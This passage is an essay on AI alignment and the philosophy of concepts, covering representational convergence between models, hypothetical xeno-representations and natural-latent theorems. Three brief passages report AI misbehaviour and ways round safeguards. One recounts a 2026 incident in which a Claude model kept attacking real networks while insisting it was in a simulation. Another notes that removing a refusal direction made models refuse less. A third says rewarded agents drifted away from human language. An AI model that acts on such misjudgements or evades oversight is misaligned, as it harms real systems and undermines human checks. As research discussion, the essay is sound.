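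Nine-year-olds and adults share many concepts, so translation between them fails only partly, which is not quite the case Davidson is targeting. Adults can express nearly everything a nine-year-old thinks, but a nine-year-old cannot express much of what adults think. Davidson sets such asymmetries aside in a parenthesis, but they may be the most important case for AI. An AI system might be able to express every human concept in its own terms while having others that people could never learn. A correct mapping from its states to human descriptions could then exist, but people would be unable to check it.

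Davidson's first step is also open to doubt. Kuhn replied that a conceptual scheme is a way of sorting things, not a set of beliefs. He thought this way of sorting has to be in place before anyone can have beliefs, and that animals have one too. His account fits AI systems better than the view that every framework comes with a language. A program that reliably wins at chess has some model of chess, even if nobody can translate anything inside it.

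Davidson could respond that we recognise the program's success only because we know what winning is. That seems correct, and it means the program's states must have something to do with outcomes that people can describe. But this common ground may be very limited. To win, the program has to track which positions are good for it, but it need not group them as a human player would.

### Would a completely foreign AI be dangerous?

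One argument in online discussions of alignment is that an AI with no grasp of human concepts could not learn from human books or equations, so it would have to rediscover science for itself. Its experiments would take time however fast its computer ran. Meanwhile, people could unplug it, and it could not manipulate them effectively or even know that they were a threat. If the AI did grasp enough human concepts to use human science, it could probably grasp human values as well, though grasping them would not mean adopting them.

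This is a good reason not to worry much about an AI that starts from nothing. It applies less to current language models, which can draw on enormous amounts of human writing to learn human concepts. There are also possibilities between total ignorance and full access to human knowledge. For example, a system could find useful regularities in recordings or DNA sequences without sharing the concepts that scientists use to describe them.

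I would put the larger weakness in the step from science to values.

The argument assumes that human concepts are shared all together or not at all, whereas Kuhn's examples suggest that frameworks differ in some places and agree in others. The hospital AI could know all of surgery and still be unable to tell a wanted operation from an unwanted one. Even an AI that had learned both surgery and consent might use one vocabulary to talk to people and another to plan.

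### Defining partial failure

If partial failure is the realistic case, a precise definition of how much of a framework translates would help. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* proposes one for mathematics. It describes hypothetical, isolated communities of artificial mathematicians and considers how anyone could tell whether two of them had arrived at the same concept.

A partial translation, on this definition, is a pair of maps. The map τ₁₂ takes a chosen set of formulas in the first community's language to formulas in the second's, and τ₂₁ goes the other way. Write Γ ⊢₁ φ when φ follows from the premises Γ by the first community's accepted reasoning. An ideal translation satisfies

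Γ ⊢₁ φ if and only if τ₁₂(Γ) ⊢₂ τ₁₂(φ)

for all the formulas in the chosen set, and the same holds in reverse. Translating a formula there and back must also return something provably equivalent to the original. The translation can therefore neither lose consequences nor add them, but it has to do this only on a limited domain.

These conditions do not solve Quine's problem. In the geometry of the projective plane, swapping the words "point" and "line" turns every theorem into another theorem. For example, "any two points lie on exactly one line" becomes "any two lines meet in exactly one point". Swapping twice restores the original, so the swap counts as an ideal translation even though it translates "point" as "line". This may not matter in pure mathematics, but a mapping for values must also preserve what the words refer to in the world, and preserving logical consequences does not ensure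 that.

Translators have limited time and computing power, so failing to find a translation does not show that none exists. The paper therefore classifies a concept's counterpart as present, absent or unresolved, and asks researchers to record how many cases stay unresolved. Suppose a search through 100 communities finds a counterpart in 60, rules one out in 10 and leaves 30 unresolved. Counterparts exist in about 86% of the resolved cases (60 of 70), but the rate across all 100 communities could be anywhere from 60% to 90%.

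A result can translate before the ideas behind it do. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in some seventeen million lines of code that a computer can check. Within a day, two organisations had certified that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis. This gave mathematicians good grounds for accepting the theorem, but working out why the argument succeeds was a separate task.

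### Unalignable words

For human languages, Hsieh and Lian put their definition of an unalignable pair into a formula. Let c(τ) be the distance by which a map τ misses the centre of the target word's cloud of uses, and n(τ) the amount by which it disturbs the order of neighbouring uses. With tolerances ε and δ, the pair is unalignable if

inf over τ of max{c(τ)/ε, n(τ)/δ} > 1,

which means that even the best map exceeds at least one tolerance. Besides missing distinctions such as honorifics, they describe two other causes, and one pair can show all three:

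- The word has changed over time. Mandarin *qíng* now means feeling or affection, but in classical texts it mainly meant the circumstances or the true state of affairs, so no single translation fits both periods.
- The words belong to different categories, and the target cloud is a flattened version of the source cloud, with fewer dimensions.

The definition depends heavily on which maps it allows. If τ could send a use to any point in the space, one could shift the whole cloud until the centres met, keeping every neighbourhood intact, and every pair would be alignable. The definition can count a pair as unalignable only if τ must send uses to actual uses of the target word. Even then, it needs a convention for applying τ to the centre of a cloud, which is usually not a use of the word.

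Hsieh and Lian do not measure the distortion of any particular pair. They cite a test in which Gemini 2.5 Flash translated ten sentences for each of 204 languages. In separate analyses of translation out of English, language family and the amount of available data each accounted for about 41% of the variation in quality. Script had no significant effect. Some families may be harder to translate into because their distinctions are unfamiliar, or just because they have less text to learn from.

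One study examined how nine models process Yami, a language of Taiwan's Orchid Island. The models' internal activity for Yami resembled their activity for related languages, but the resemblance also closely tracked how much text each language has online. The researchers then restricted part of the training to neurons that seemed specific to Yami, which gave no demonstrated advantage over choosing the same number of neurons at random. This result helps assess whether engineers can make use of a pattern inside a model, but it doesn't settle whether any Yami concept lacks a counterpart in other languages.

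### Which mismatches remain possible?

A total mismatch of concepts is not a serious possibility for an AI that learns from human writing and carries out requests in human language. Davidson also argued that people could not recognise such a mismatch if they met one, though his argument does not rule one out.

Three kinds of partial mismatch remain possible. An AI's categories may cut across human ones in particular areas, which could keep it from ranking outcomes as people do. It may have concepts that people cannot learn, so they could not check a mapping between the two frameworks even if it were correct. And several mappings may fit every question people have asked so far but give different answers in a case nobody has thought of. Any of these could do harm even if it affected only a small part of the framework. For example, an AI could agree with people about almost every sentence they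 ever utter and differ only over which beings count as persons.

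## Do current AI systems use concepts that people lack?

Nobody has yet shown that an AI system uses a concept people cannot express. Researchers have found many familiar concepts inside language models, and models trained on different data overlap somewhat in which things they treat as similar. But most of the methods behind these findings start from human concepts, so they would probably miss a concept that people lack.

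### Human concepts inside language models

A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them in a series of layers. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and some concepts correspond to directions in that space. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) reviews several examples. Arditi and colleagues found a direction associated with refusing requests. Removing it made models refuse much less often, and adding it made them refuse more. Engels and colleagues found that models arrange the days of the week in a circle and use it to do arithmetic with days.

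The refusal experiment is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that the direction affects what the model does, but it doesn't fully establish what the direction represents. Philosophers call one version of this difficulty the disjunction problem. If an internal state occurs in response to horses, and also to cows on a dark night, it might represent horses and be wrong about the cows, or it might represent "horse or cow in the dark" and be right in both cases. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that claims about convergence between models face this problem too, because measuring how similar two representations are doesn't establish what either one represents.

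### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that different models are converging on a shared statistical model of the reality behind both pictures and text. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall, with pictures and text as the shadows. If very different models ended up with the same representation, the world itself might determine which concepts are useful.

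The numbers in one model cannot be compared directly with those in another, so Huh and colleagues compared which items each model treats as similar. They gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. For each picture, they found the other pictures nearest to it in the vision model. They then checked how many of those pictures' captions were also among the nearest to the original picture's caption in the language model. The neighbour overlap is the average share of nearest neighbours that the two models have in common.

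Language models that were better at predicting text overlapped more with vision models. Among 78 vision models, the more capable ones also agreed more with each other. But the highest overlap between a vision model and a language model was only about 0.16, which means that, on average, they shared fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbours. Chance would give about 0.01 in a set of 1,024 items, so the agreement is real, but most of the neighbours differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this mismatch is noise or a real difference between the models.

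They also give a theoretical reason to expect convergence. Some models learn by predicting which observations occur together. Under idealised conditions, such a model represents observations a and b as lists of numbers f(a) and f(b) whose similarity is

⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + c,

where c is a constant. The fraction compares how often a and b occur together with how often they would by chance. If every event in the world had exactly one picture and exactly one caption, pictures and captions would have the same probabilities of occurring together, and both models would learn the same similarities. Real pictures and captions do not match up like this. Huh and colleagues give the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is easy to write but hard to photograph.

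Complete agreement about how similar things are does not guarantee shared concepts. Huh and colleagues found that the co-occurrence of colours, in either images or text, roughly reproduces how similar people perceive those colours to be. Yet Russian requires speakers to distinguish lighter blue (*goluboy*) from darker blue (*siniy*), while English has one word for both, so two people could agree about how similar any two shades are and still draw the boundaries in different places. What a rule about "persons" or "consent" covers also depends on where the boundaries of those concepts lie.

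### How much of the convergence is real?

Gröger, Wen and Brbić's *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) identified two ways larger models can get higher similarity scores without their representations being more alike. Wider models use more numbers to represent each item, which raises some scores even when the representations are unrelated. Deeper models have more layers, and researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances of a high score.

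To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and again recorded the best match. They repeated this many times to find a threshold t that unrelated data would rarely exceed. A score s, with a maximum of 1, then becomes

(s − t) / (1 − t),

or zero if s is below t. Suppose a small model scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25, and a large model scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.375. Both have a calibrated score of 0.20, so the large model's apparent advantage came from its size.

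Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures. One of the global measures they tested, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of items at once. Its correlation with the language models' capability fell from 0.86 before calibration to 0.45 afterwards. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. More capable models matched more closely on which items were close neighbours, but not on the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the global convergence largely disappears, although a correlation of 0.45 suggests that some of it may remain.

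Other researchers soon challenged both parts of this result. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that the agreement about neighbours may be quite coarse. In a small collection, a vision model and a language model may pick the same neighbour for a picture of a car because nothing closer is available. In a large one, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When the collection grew from 1,024 items to 15 million, the overlap between the two models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Two vision models, or two language models, still had an overlap between 0.35 and 0.62, so fine-grained agreement was possible. The overlap between vision and language held steady only when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection.

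Longer captions helped, but the improvement levelled off at 100 to 250 words. Huh and colleagues had reported a rise with capability, but newer language models did not continue it when Koepke and colleagues measured capability with tests of reasoning and knowledge.

Researchers disagree about global convergence. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) connected all the items into a single network, keeping the total length of the links as short as possible. More capable models shared more of these links, even after calibration, which seemed to show global agreement. But *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that about 88% of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the measure mostly repeated the local result.

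You and colleagues also required the lengths of shared links to match. The global score kept about 83% of its value under a loose requirement, but less than 6% under one so strict that a 1% mismatch removed nearly two thirds of a link's weight. Such a strict test was bound to lower the score, so the more informative result is that the advantage of capable models also shrank as the requirement tightened.

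Shi and colleagues also think the calibration may have removed a real trend. The threshold for the best match can rise with the number of dimensions a model effectively uses, so calibration lowers some models' scores more than others'. When they chose the layer in advance, either halfway through the language model or at its end, CKA still trended in the same direction with model size after calibration. It is therefore still an open question whether models converge globally.

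For human values, the lack of fine-grained agreement may matter more. A wanted and an unwanted operation can look identical in a photograph and have nearly the same surgical description. Two systems could agree about what counts as an operation and still disagree about whether to group these two cases together.

### Would people converge with the models?

None of these comparisons includes a person, and Pierucci and colleagues point out that two models could converge on the same distinction without people having a concept for it. Huh and colleagues do cite evidence that neural network activity resembles brain activity, but they also acknowledge that researchers often try to build systems that imitate human reasoning. This could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

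The simplest explanation for the convergence is that the models learn from the same human sources. People wrote the text and chose what to photograph. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) notes that models with the same training data may just be getting better at learning its quirks. Convergence between vision and language is stronger evidence because the data are so different, but a caption still records what a person noticed in a picture. Alexei Efros, a co-author of the study by Koepke and colleagues, told the magazine that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contained very similar information by design.

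Similar architectures may also explain some of the similarity between models. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA score of 0.864 between untrained language models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones, so a high score need not reflect anything the models learned. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), three models of one architecture had higher CKA scores with each other than with a model of a different architecture, though neighbour overlap did not distinguish same-architecture pairs from mixed pairs.

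If shared human data explains the convergence, that is somewhat reassuring about current language models, because human concepts help predict human text. It is less reassuring about systems that learn in other ways. Many human languages have few words for smells, but neural networks have learned maps of smell from molecular structure, and one such map predicts the responses of distantly related animals. Later training may also move systems away from human concepts. Lee and colleagues found that agents that began by communicating in human language drifted away from it when they were rewarded only for completing a task.

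### Comparing human and model categories

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compares how people and more than 40 language models group words. The human data are ratings from classic psychology experiments, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories such as furniture and birds. The researchers sorted each model's internal representations of the words into as many groups as people had used, then measured agreement with the human groups on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Agreement averaged about 0.45 for the models' input layers and 0.55 for each model's best layer. BERT-large, a small model from an older generation, reached 0.60.

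The models did much worse on typicality. People consider a robin a better example of a bird than a bat, but for most models the correlation with such ratings was below 0.2. This was measured at the input layer, before the model has processed any context, so later layers may match people better. The study also excluded closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude because their internal representations are not available.

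*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) summarises a more favourable result from Du and colleagues. They analysed 4.7 million judgements about which of three objects was the odd one out, using a set of 1,854 objects. They found that 66 dimensions that people can interpret could explain the judgements, and that the models' representations aligned strongly with human ones.

Both studies show how well models reproduce human distinctions, but neither could easily reveal distinctions that people don't make. Shani and colleagues fixed the number of groups to match the human categories, and the other study used only objects that people already have names for.

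### Xeno-representations

Pierucci and colleagues ask about the extra distinctions directly. They call the set of distinctions that a model represents and uses M. Those that people can adequately relate to their own concepts form a subset H, and the rest form X:

M = H ∪ X, with H ∩ X = ∅.

The members of X are "xeno-representations", concepts that the model has and people lack. The hospital AI had the reverse problem, because it lacked the human distinction between a wanted and an unwanted operation. Human concepts that a model does not represent, like that one, are outside M.

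The boundary between H and X depends on what counts as an adequate interpretation, and there is no precise threshold for that. The boundary can also move when people learn new concepts. For example, chess players have learned concepts that researchers extracted from a chess program, and those concepts would then belong to H.

Pierucci and colleagues imagine a feature that would respond to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch that changes the result of a program. "Violated expectation" roughly describes all four, but the model might be tracking something more specific. They have not found such a feature, and their other examples are also hypothetical.

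### Does the counting argument help?

There is a mathematical argument that human descriptions cannot cover every possible distinction. Any set of a model's internal states counts as a property, since each state is either in the set or outside it. If there are infinitely many states, Cantor's theorem implies that the properties cannot all be put in a numbered list. Finite descriptions can be put in such a list, so some properties have no finite description.

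Real computers have finitely many states, so the argument becomes one about the length of descriptions. Ten artificial neurons that are each either on or off have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 joint states, and therefore 2¹⁰²⁴ properties, if each set of states counts as a property. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ descriptions are shorter than 1,000 bits, so at most one property in about 17 million can have such a short description.

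This is correct, but ten light switches have the same number of states and properties, and nobody would conclude that they use concepts beyond human understanding. Nearly all of these properties are arbitrary collections of states that play no role in how the system works.

A further problem with the infinite version is that no real network could compute a property that lacks a finite description. Pierucci and colleagues count computer code as a description, and a real network is a program with a finite number of stored values. Any distinction it computes therefore has a finite description, even if it is billions of numbers long.

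The important question is whether people can understand descriptions of the distinctions a model actually uses. Hewitt and colleagues raised the same issue when they argued that people cannot think efficiently with very long descriptions of machine concepts. Counting possible properties cannot show how often a trained model uses distinctions that lack understandable descriptions, and Pierucci and colleagues agree that the question is empirical.

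### Identifying a representation before interpreting it

Pierucci and colleagues' more useful proposal is a way to investigate whether AI systems use concepts that people lack. Researchers usually choose a concept, such as deception, and look for it inside a model. The proposal is to start instead with a structure in the model that recurs across many inputs, and to test whether it affects behaviour before asking what it means.

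Let Z be the structure's internal value and Y some measurable outcome, such as which tool the model chooses. Researchers change Z from z to z + δ and check whether

P(Y | do(Z = z + δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(Z = z)),

where "do" means that they set the value themselves instead of waiting for it to occur. They compare the effect with random changes of the same size, because almost any large disturbance can alter a model's output. They also test it on data that they did not use to find the structure. If the structure and its effects are stable but every proposed interpretation fits poorly, it is a candidate xeno-representation.

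A feature can have a strange effect without representing a concept that people lack. One of the hypothetical features makes distant words more likely to share a certain letter, which is odd but easy to describe. Failing to find an interpretation is also weak evidence that none exists, since somebody might think of one later. The procedure could still be useful for safety if it never proves that a concept is foreign, because researchers could monitor a structure that reliably precedes harmful actions even if they don't know what it represents.

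An incident from 2026 shows why a readable explanation might not be enough. Anthropic told Claude models that they were working in simulated networks, but a configuration mistake let them reach real ones. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite substantial evidence that it was not. Making that evidence clearer did not reliably stop its attacks, and Anthropic warned against inferring what Claude "believed" from its written reasoning alone. The incident suggests that a familiar word like "belief" can be a poor guide to what caused an action, though Pierucci and colleagues do not treat it as evidence of a xeno-representation.

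### The sampling problem

Researchers keep finding familiar concepts in models, which may seem surprising if models can represent so many things. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has found extraterrestrial life in such a large universe. They argue that researchers find familiar concepts because they have mostly searched for human ones. For example, researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to detect a property from a model's activations, but somebody must first label examples of that property.

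If researchers test a model for 500 human concepts and find 450 of them, they have good evidence that the model represents many human concepts. But they learn almost nothing about what else it represents, because they would get the same result whether it had 10,000 concepts that people lack or none.

Some methods, such as sparse autoencoders, break activations down into recurring components without needing labels. But researchers commonly judge these methods by whether people can label the results, which again favours familiar concepts. Counting the components that nobody can label would be more informative, though the count would not equal the number of concepts that people lack. In toy models, networks store more features than they have dimensions by letting them overlap, so a confusing component may be a mixture of ordinary features. It may also have little effect on the computation. Menon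 and colleagues found that some components had limited causal effect even though they correlated with interpretable features of the input.

Tools that turn an AI system's internal states into text could help estimate what human language leaves out, by measuring how much of a state is lost. But some of that loss could come from the tool rather than from the limits of human concepts.

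## When is a mapping between two frameworks guaranteed to exist?

Experiments can show that one model has a particular human concept, but they don't guarantee that the next model will have it, or that the same model will keep it after more training. Researchers have tried to provide such guarantees mathematically. The earliest attempt was a procedure for an agent that replaces its world model and must carry its goal over to the new one.

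In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc calls the kind of problem the diamond maximiser had an "ontological crisis". His example is an agent that must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then switches from classical physics to a quantum model that contains no atoms. The programmers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the programmers care about the world, and the readings are only a proxy that the agent might manipulate.

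### Matching old states to new ones

De Blanc's procedure works on models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent acts, the world enters a new state, and the agent gets a sensor reading that depends on that state. For each action x, the matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The matrix A gives the probability of each reading in each state. Subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models.

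The utility function U accepts only old states, so the agent needs a map φ from new states to old ones. It can then score its new states with U∘φ, which has the same form as v(a) = u(τ(a)) in the type argument. The map can be uncertain and give each new state a probability of corresponding to each old one. De Blanc also looks for a map ψ in the other direction, and asks for two things:

- Either model should be able to stand in for the other. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there and translates back, it should get roughly what the new model predicts. So ψT₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ, and φT₁ˣψ should be close to T₀ˣ.
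- Translation should preserve the sensor readings, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁ψ should be close to A₀.

The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)],

which is zero when P and Q are the same and grows as Q becomes a worse guide to data that come from P. Its unit is the bit. The procedure chooses φ and ψ to make the sum of all these divergences as small as possible.

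In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five locations. De Blanc ran a search that started from random maps and made small changes until none improved the result. The best of ten runs matched the left end to the left end and the right end to the right end. It mapped new locations 2 and 4 to old locations 2 and 3, and mapped the new middle location to each of those two with a probability of about one half. The right-hand end of the new corridor therefore gets a utility of 1 and everything else gets 0, which is the desired result.

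De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the ends of the corridor, but the new middle location comes back as itself only 28% of the time. This loss is harmless here because the agent's goal doesn't depend on where it is in the middle of the corridor. If its goal had been to stand in old location 2, standing in the new middle location would have counted as half a success.

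### Why the best match can be a bad one

Even in this tiny example, the search got stuck on different answers depending on where it started, and de Blanc accepts that it would be far too slow for large models. A faster search would not fix the main weakness, which is that the score measures only how well the predictions fit and does not depend on the goal.

Suppose both corridor models also include a permanent fact that the agent can neither sense nor influence, such as whether a name is engraved on a spacecraft that has left the solar system. One φ maps "engraved" to "engraved" and "not engraved" to "not engraved", and another swaps them. Both fit equally well, because no action or reading depends on the engraving. If the agent's goal is for the name to be there, the swapped map reverses the goal and still gets the best possible score. De Blanc requires that the labels on states make no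 difference to φ. This is sensible because a learned model's states come without labels, but here only the labels distinguish the right map from the wrong one.

The procedure also has no threshold for rejecting a match, so it returns the closest one even if the new model contains nothing like what the agent valued. De Blanc expects the two models to resemble each other because both resemble reality, but the procedure does not check this assumption. He calls the method ad hoc and hopes that others will find better ones.

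### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask which concepts would have a match in any model that makes the same predictions, however different its internal structure, rather than looking for the best match between two given models. They offer this approach as an answer to Quine's worry about indeterminacy.

Their theorem applies to any two agents that reason with probabilities. Let one be a person and the other an AI, and suppose they assign the same probabilities to everything that might happen in two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. The person explains these with a latent variable Λ, and the AI explains them with its own latent variable or variables, Γ. Two properties matter:

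- Mediation: for someone who knows the latent, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ). A die's bias mediates between the first hundred rolls and the next hundred, because it fully explains why they resemble each other.
- Redundancy: each part determines the latent by itself, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. The colour of a bicycle is redundant across a photograph of it if any small patch reveals the colour.

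A natural latent has both properties. The standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. You can determine the temperature very precisely from any reasonably large chunk of the gas, and once you know it, the detailed state of one chunk gives you almost no information about a distant one.

The theorem applies when Λ and Γ both mediate between X₁ and X₂. The person can then be certain that Λ is a function of Γ, whatever Γ the AI uses, if and only if Λ is a natural latent.

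A mapping for values needs to go in this direction, from the AI's latents Γ to the human concept Λ. If Λ = h(Γ), and people's utility u depends only on Λ, the AI can score its own states with u(h(Γ)). Only the human concept has to be natural. The AI's latents need to explain the dependence between the two parts, but they can contain any amount of other information. If they are also natural, each side's latent is a function of the other's.

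### The proof

When the conditions hold exactly, the proof is short. Suppose Λ is natural, and fix any value of Γ. Because Γ mediates, X₁ and X₂ are independent given that value, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). Both of these equal Λ, so Λ is independent of itself given that value. A variable can be independent of itself only if it has just one possible value. Each value of Γ therefore leaves one possible value of Λ, so Λ is a function of Γ.

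For the other half, suppose that Λ is a function of every Γ the AI could use. The AI could use X₁ itself as its latent, because someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁ again. So Λ must be a function of X₁. The AI could also use X₂, so Λ must be a function of X₂ too. Λ is therefore redundant, and since the theorem assumes that it mediates, it is natural.

The first half of the proof does not require Λ to be a mediator. Any redundant variable is a function of any mediator, so the guarantee also covers the bicycle's colour, even if the colour leaves most of the photograph unexplained. The assumption that Λ mediates excludes trivial cases such as a constant, which is a function of everything but useless as a concept.

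### A thousand coin flips

Redundancy rarely holds exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. It uses conditional entropy, H(Λ | X), which is the average uncertainty about Λ that remains for someone who knows X. The outcome of a fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit. If Γ mediates with an error of at most ε_med bits, and each part leaves at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about Λ, then

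H(Λ | Γ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol has a coin and considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is the side that came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips.

The flips are independent given the coin's bias, so the bias mediates exactly between the two batches and ε_med is 0. The first batch determines its own median. The second batch nearly always has the same median, but the two can differ if the coin is close to fair. With 1,000 flips, Carol can estimate the bias to within about 0.03, so she is seriously uncertain about the median only if the bias lies between roughly 0.47 and 0.53. The probability of this is about 0.06, and the median carries up to one bit, so the redundancy error should be about 0.06 bits. The exact calculation gives 0.058.

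The bound is then 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. An AI might model the flips with a complicated neural network that has no variable called "bias", but if some part of the network explains why the two batches resemble each other, that part must still determine Carol's median to within 0.12 bits. Only one of the two redundancy conditions has any error, so a more careful version of the proof lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. For the bias itself, the actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

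The median is redundant but does not mediate. Someone who knows only that heads came up more often in the first batch can still learn a lot about the second batch from the exact count in the first. A mapping therefore exists from the bias to the median, but not from the median to the bias.

### How exact can a natural latent be?

A small amount of noise can destroy an exact natural latent. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) gives the example of a random bit and its copy. If the copy is perfect, the bit is a natural latent. If there is a 1% chance that another random bit replaces the copy, the two still share 0.955 bits of information, but only a constant can be determined with certainty from each of them alone.

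Almost every useful case therefore depends on the approximate theorem, and there is a limit to how good the approximation can be. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) calculates this limit for two measurements with a joint normal distribution. If a latent fully explains their correlation, each measurement alone misses some of the information about it. As the measurements become more alike, the smallest possible amount missing approaches half a bit, and it falls to zero only if they are identical. The reason can be seen with a biased die. After one long run of rolls, a second run of the same length doubles the sample, which halves the variance of the estimated bias. This adds ½ log₂ 2 bits of information, or half a bit, however long the runs are. A latent can do better by leaving some of the correlation unexplained, but when the measurements are nearly identical, either the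 unexplained correlation or the missing information will still be about 0.2 bits or more.

The missing half-bit matters little for most purposes. Having it would mean knowing a temperature, for example, about 1.4 times as precisely. This would matter only to people whose ranking of outcomes depended on that added precision.

The theorem also assumes that a latent can be computed from the observations, while many models use latents with some randomness of their own. Wentworth and Lorell once thought they had proved that any approximately natural latent of the random kind implies one of the computable kind with at most nine times the error, but two other researchers found a flaw. *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, published by Lorell in August 2026, gives a computer-checked proof with a factor of 1,771 instead of nine. Others soon reduced the factor to 96 and showed that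 it cannot be below about 1.95. With a factor of 96, a total error of 0.01 bits could still become almost one bit, so for now the result helps only when the original latent fits extremely well.

### What the theorem leaves open

Unlike De Blanc's procedure, the natural latent theorem guarantees that a mapping, h, exists. But it doesn't provide a way to find h, which could be very hard. For example, an AI might store X₁ in encrypted form. The encrypted version would still mediate between X₁ and X₂, so any natural latent would be a function of it, but computing that function would require breaking the encryption.

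The same gap affects stability. Suppose de Blanc's agent replaces classical physics with quantum physics. If its new latents explain why distant parts of the gas resemble each other, they must still encode the temperature, so its goal has a counterpart in the new model. But the function h that computed the temperature from the old latents may give nonsense when applied to the new ones, so somebody would have to find a new h after every such change.

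A concept that fails the conditions may still translate. The number of sixes in the first hundred rolls of a die is not redundant, since it cannot be determined from the next hundred rolls. An AI that keeps only the die's bias cannot recover the number, but one that remembers every roll can. The theorem does not guarantee a translation for such a concept, so people have to examine the particular AI to find out whether one exists.

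Many everyday concepts probably do not fit the conditions as they stand. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* suggests that concepts like "car" and "tree" are built from several latents, each natural over different things. It is an open question whether "consent" or "person" could be built this way. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation is one attempt to handle such structures. It allows a separate latent for each group of observations (*A summary of Condensation*, 2026). For example, if points fall into clusters, and the clusters into larger groups, one latent might hold the centre of a cluster and another the centre of a group.

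For any set of observations, the summed information of all the latents that contribute to it is at least the information in the observations themselves. A perfect condensation reaches this minimum for every set at once. Two agents with perfect condensations of the same observations must agree, in that each concept, together with the broader concepts above it, is a function of the other agent's counterpart and the broader concepts above that. Agreement between natural latents is a special case. Perfection is again a strict requirement, since a single observation must determine every latent that contributes to it. When the fit is imperfect, information can leak into neighbouring concepts and the guarantee weakens.

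### Tiny mixtures

The assumption that both sides make the same predictions may be the hardest to satisfy, because people would most want an AI's help where it predicts better than they do. The two sides need to agree only about X₁ and X₂, so the AI can know much more about the rest of the world. But two agents will seldom agree exactly even about X₁ and X₂, and *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth, 2024) presents a case where nearly equal predictions do not lead to nearly equivalent latents.

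A cable carries a message of one million random bits. If it works, the output X₂ is identical to the input X₁. If it is broken, the output is random and independent of the input. An optimistic agent gives a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ to the cable being broken, and a pessimistic agent gives the same probability to it working. The optimist's natural latent is the message itself, which explains why the two ends match. The pessimist expects the ends to be unrelated, so an empty latent is natural for it. Both latents satisfy the conditions to within about 2⁻³⁰ bits. The KL divergence between the agents' predictions is about 50 bits in either direction, which is tiny compared with the length of the message, yet the optimist's latent contains a million more bits of information about the message than the pessimist's.

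It is debatable whether these agents nearly agree, since they expect completely different things from the cable. Wentworth accepts that the KL divergence may be the wrong measure of closeness here, although he wants to keep some of its mathematical properties. In *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* (2024), he and Lorell call tiny mixtures the main remaining loophole but reply that the agents could in principle settle their disagreement by experiment, because they predict different things. One message through the cable would be enough. If the output matched the input, the pessimist's odds that the cable works would rise by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, which easily outweighs the initial 2⁻⁵⁰.

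This is a good reply when the experiment is easy to run. It helps less when a person and an AI disagree about the consequences of an irreversible action, because the AI would have to take the action to run the experiment.

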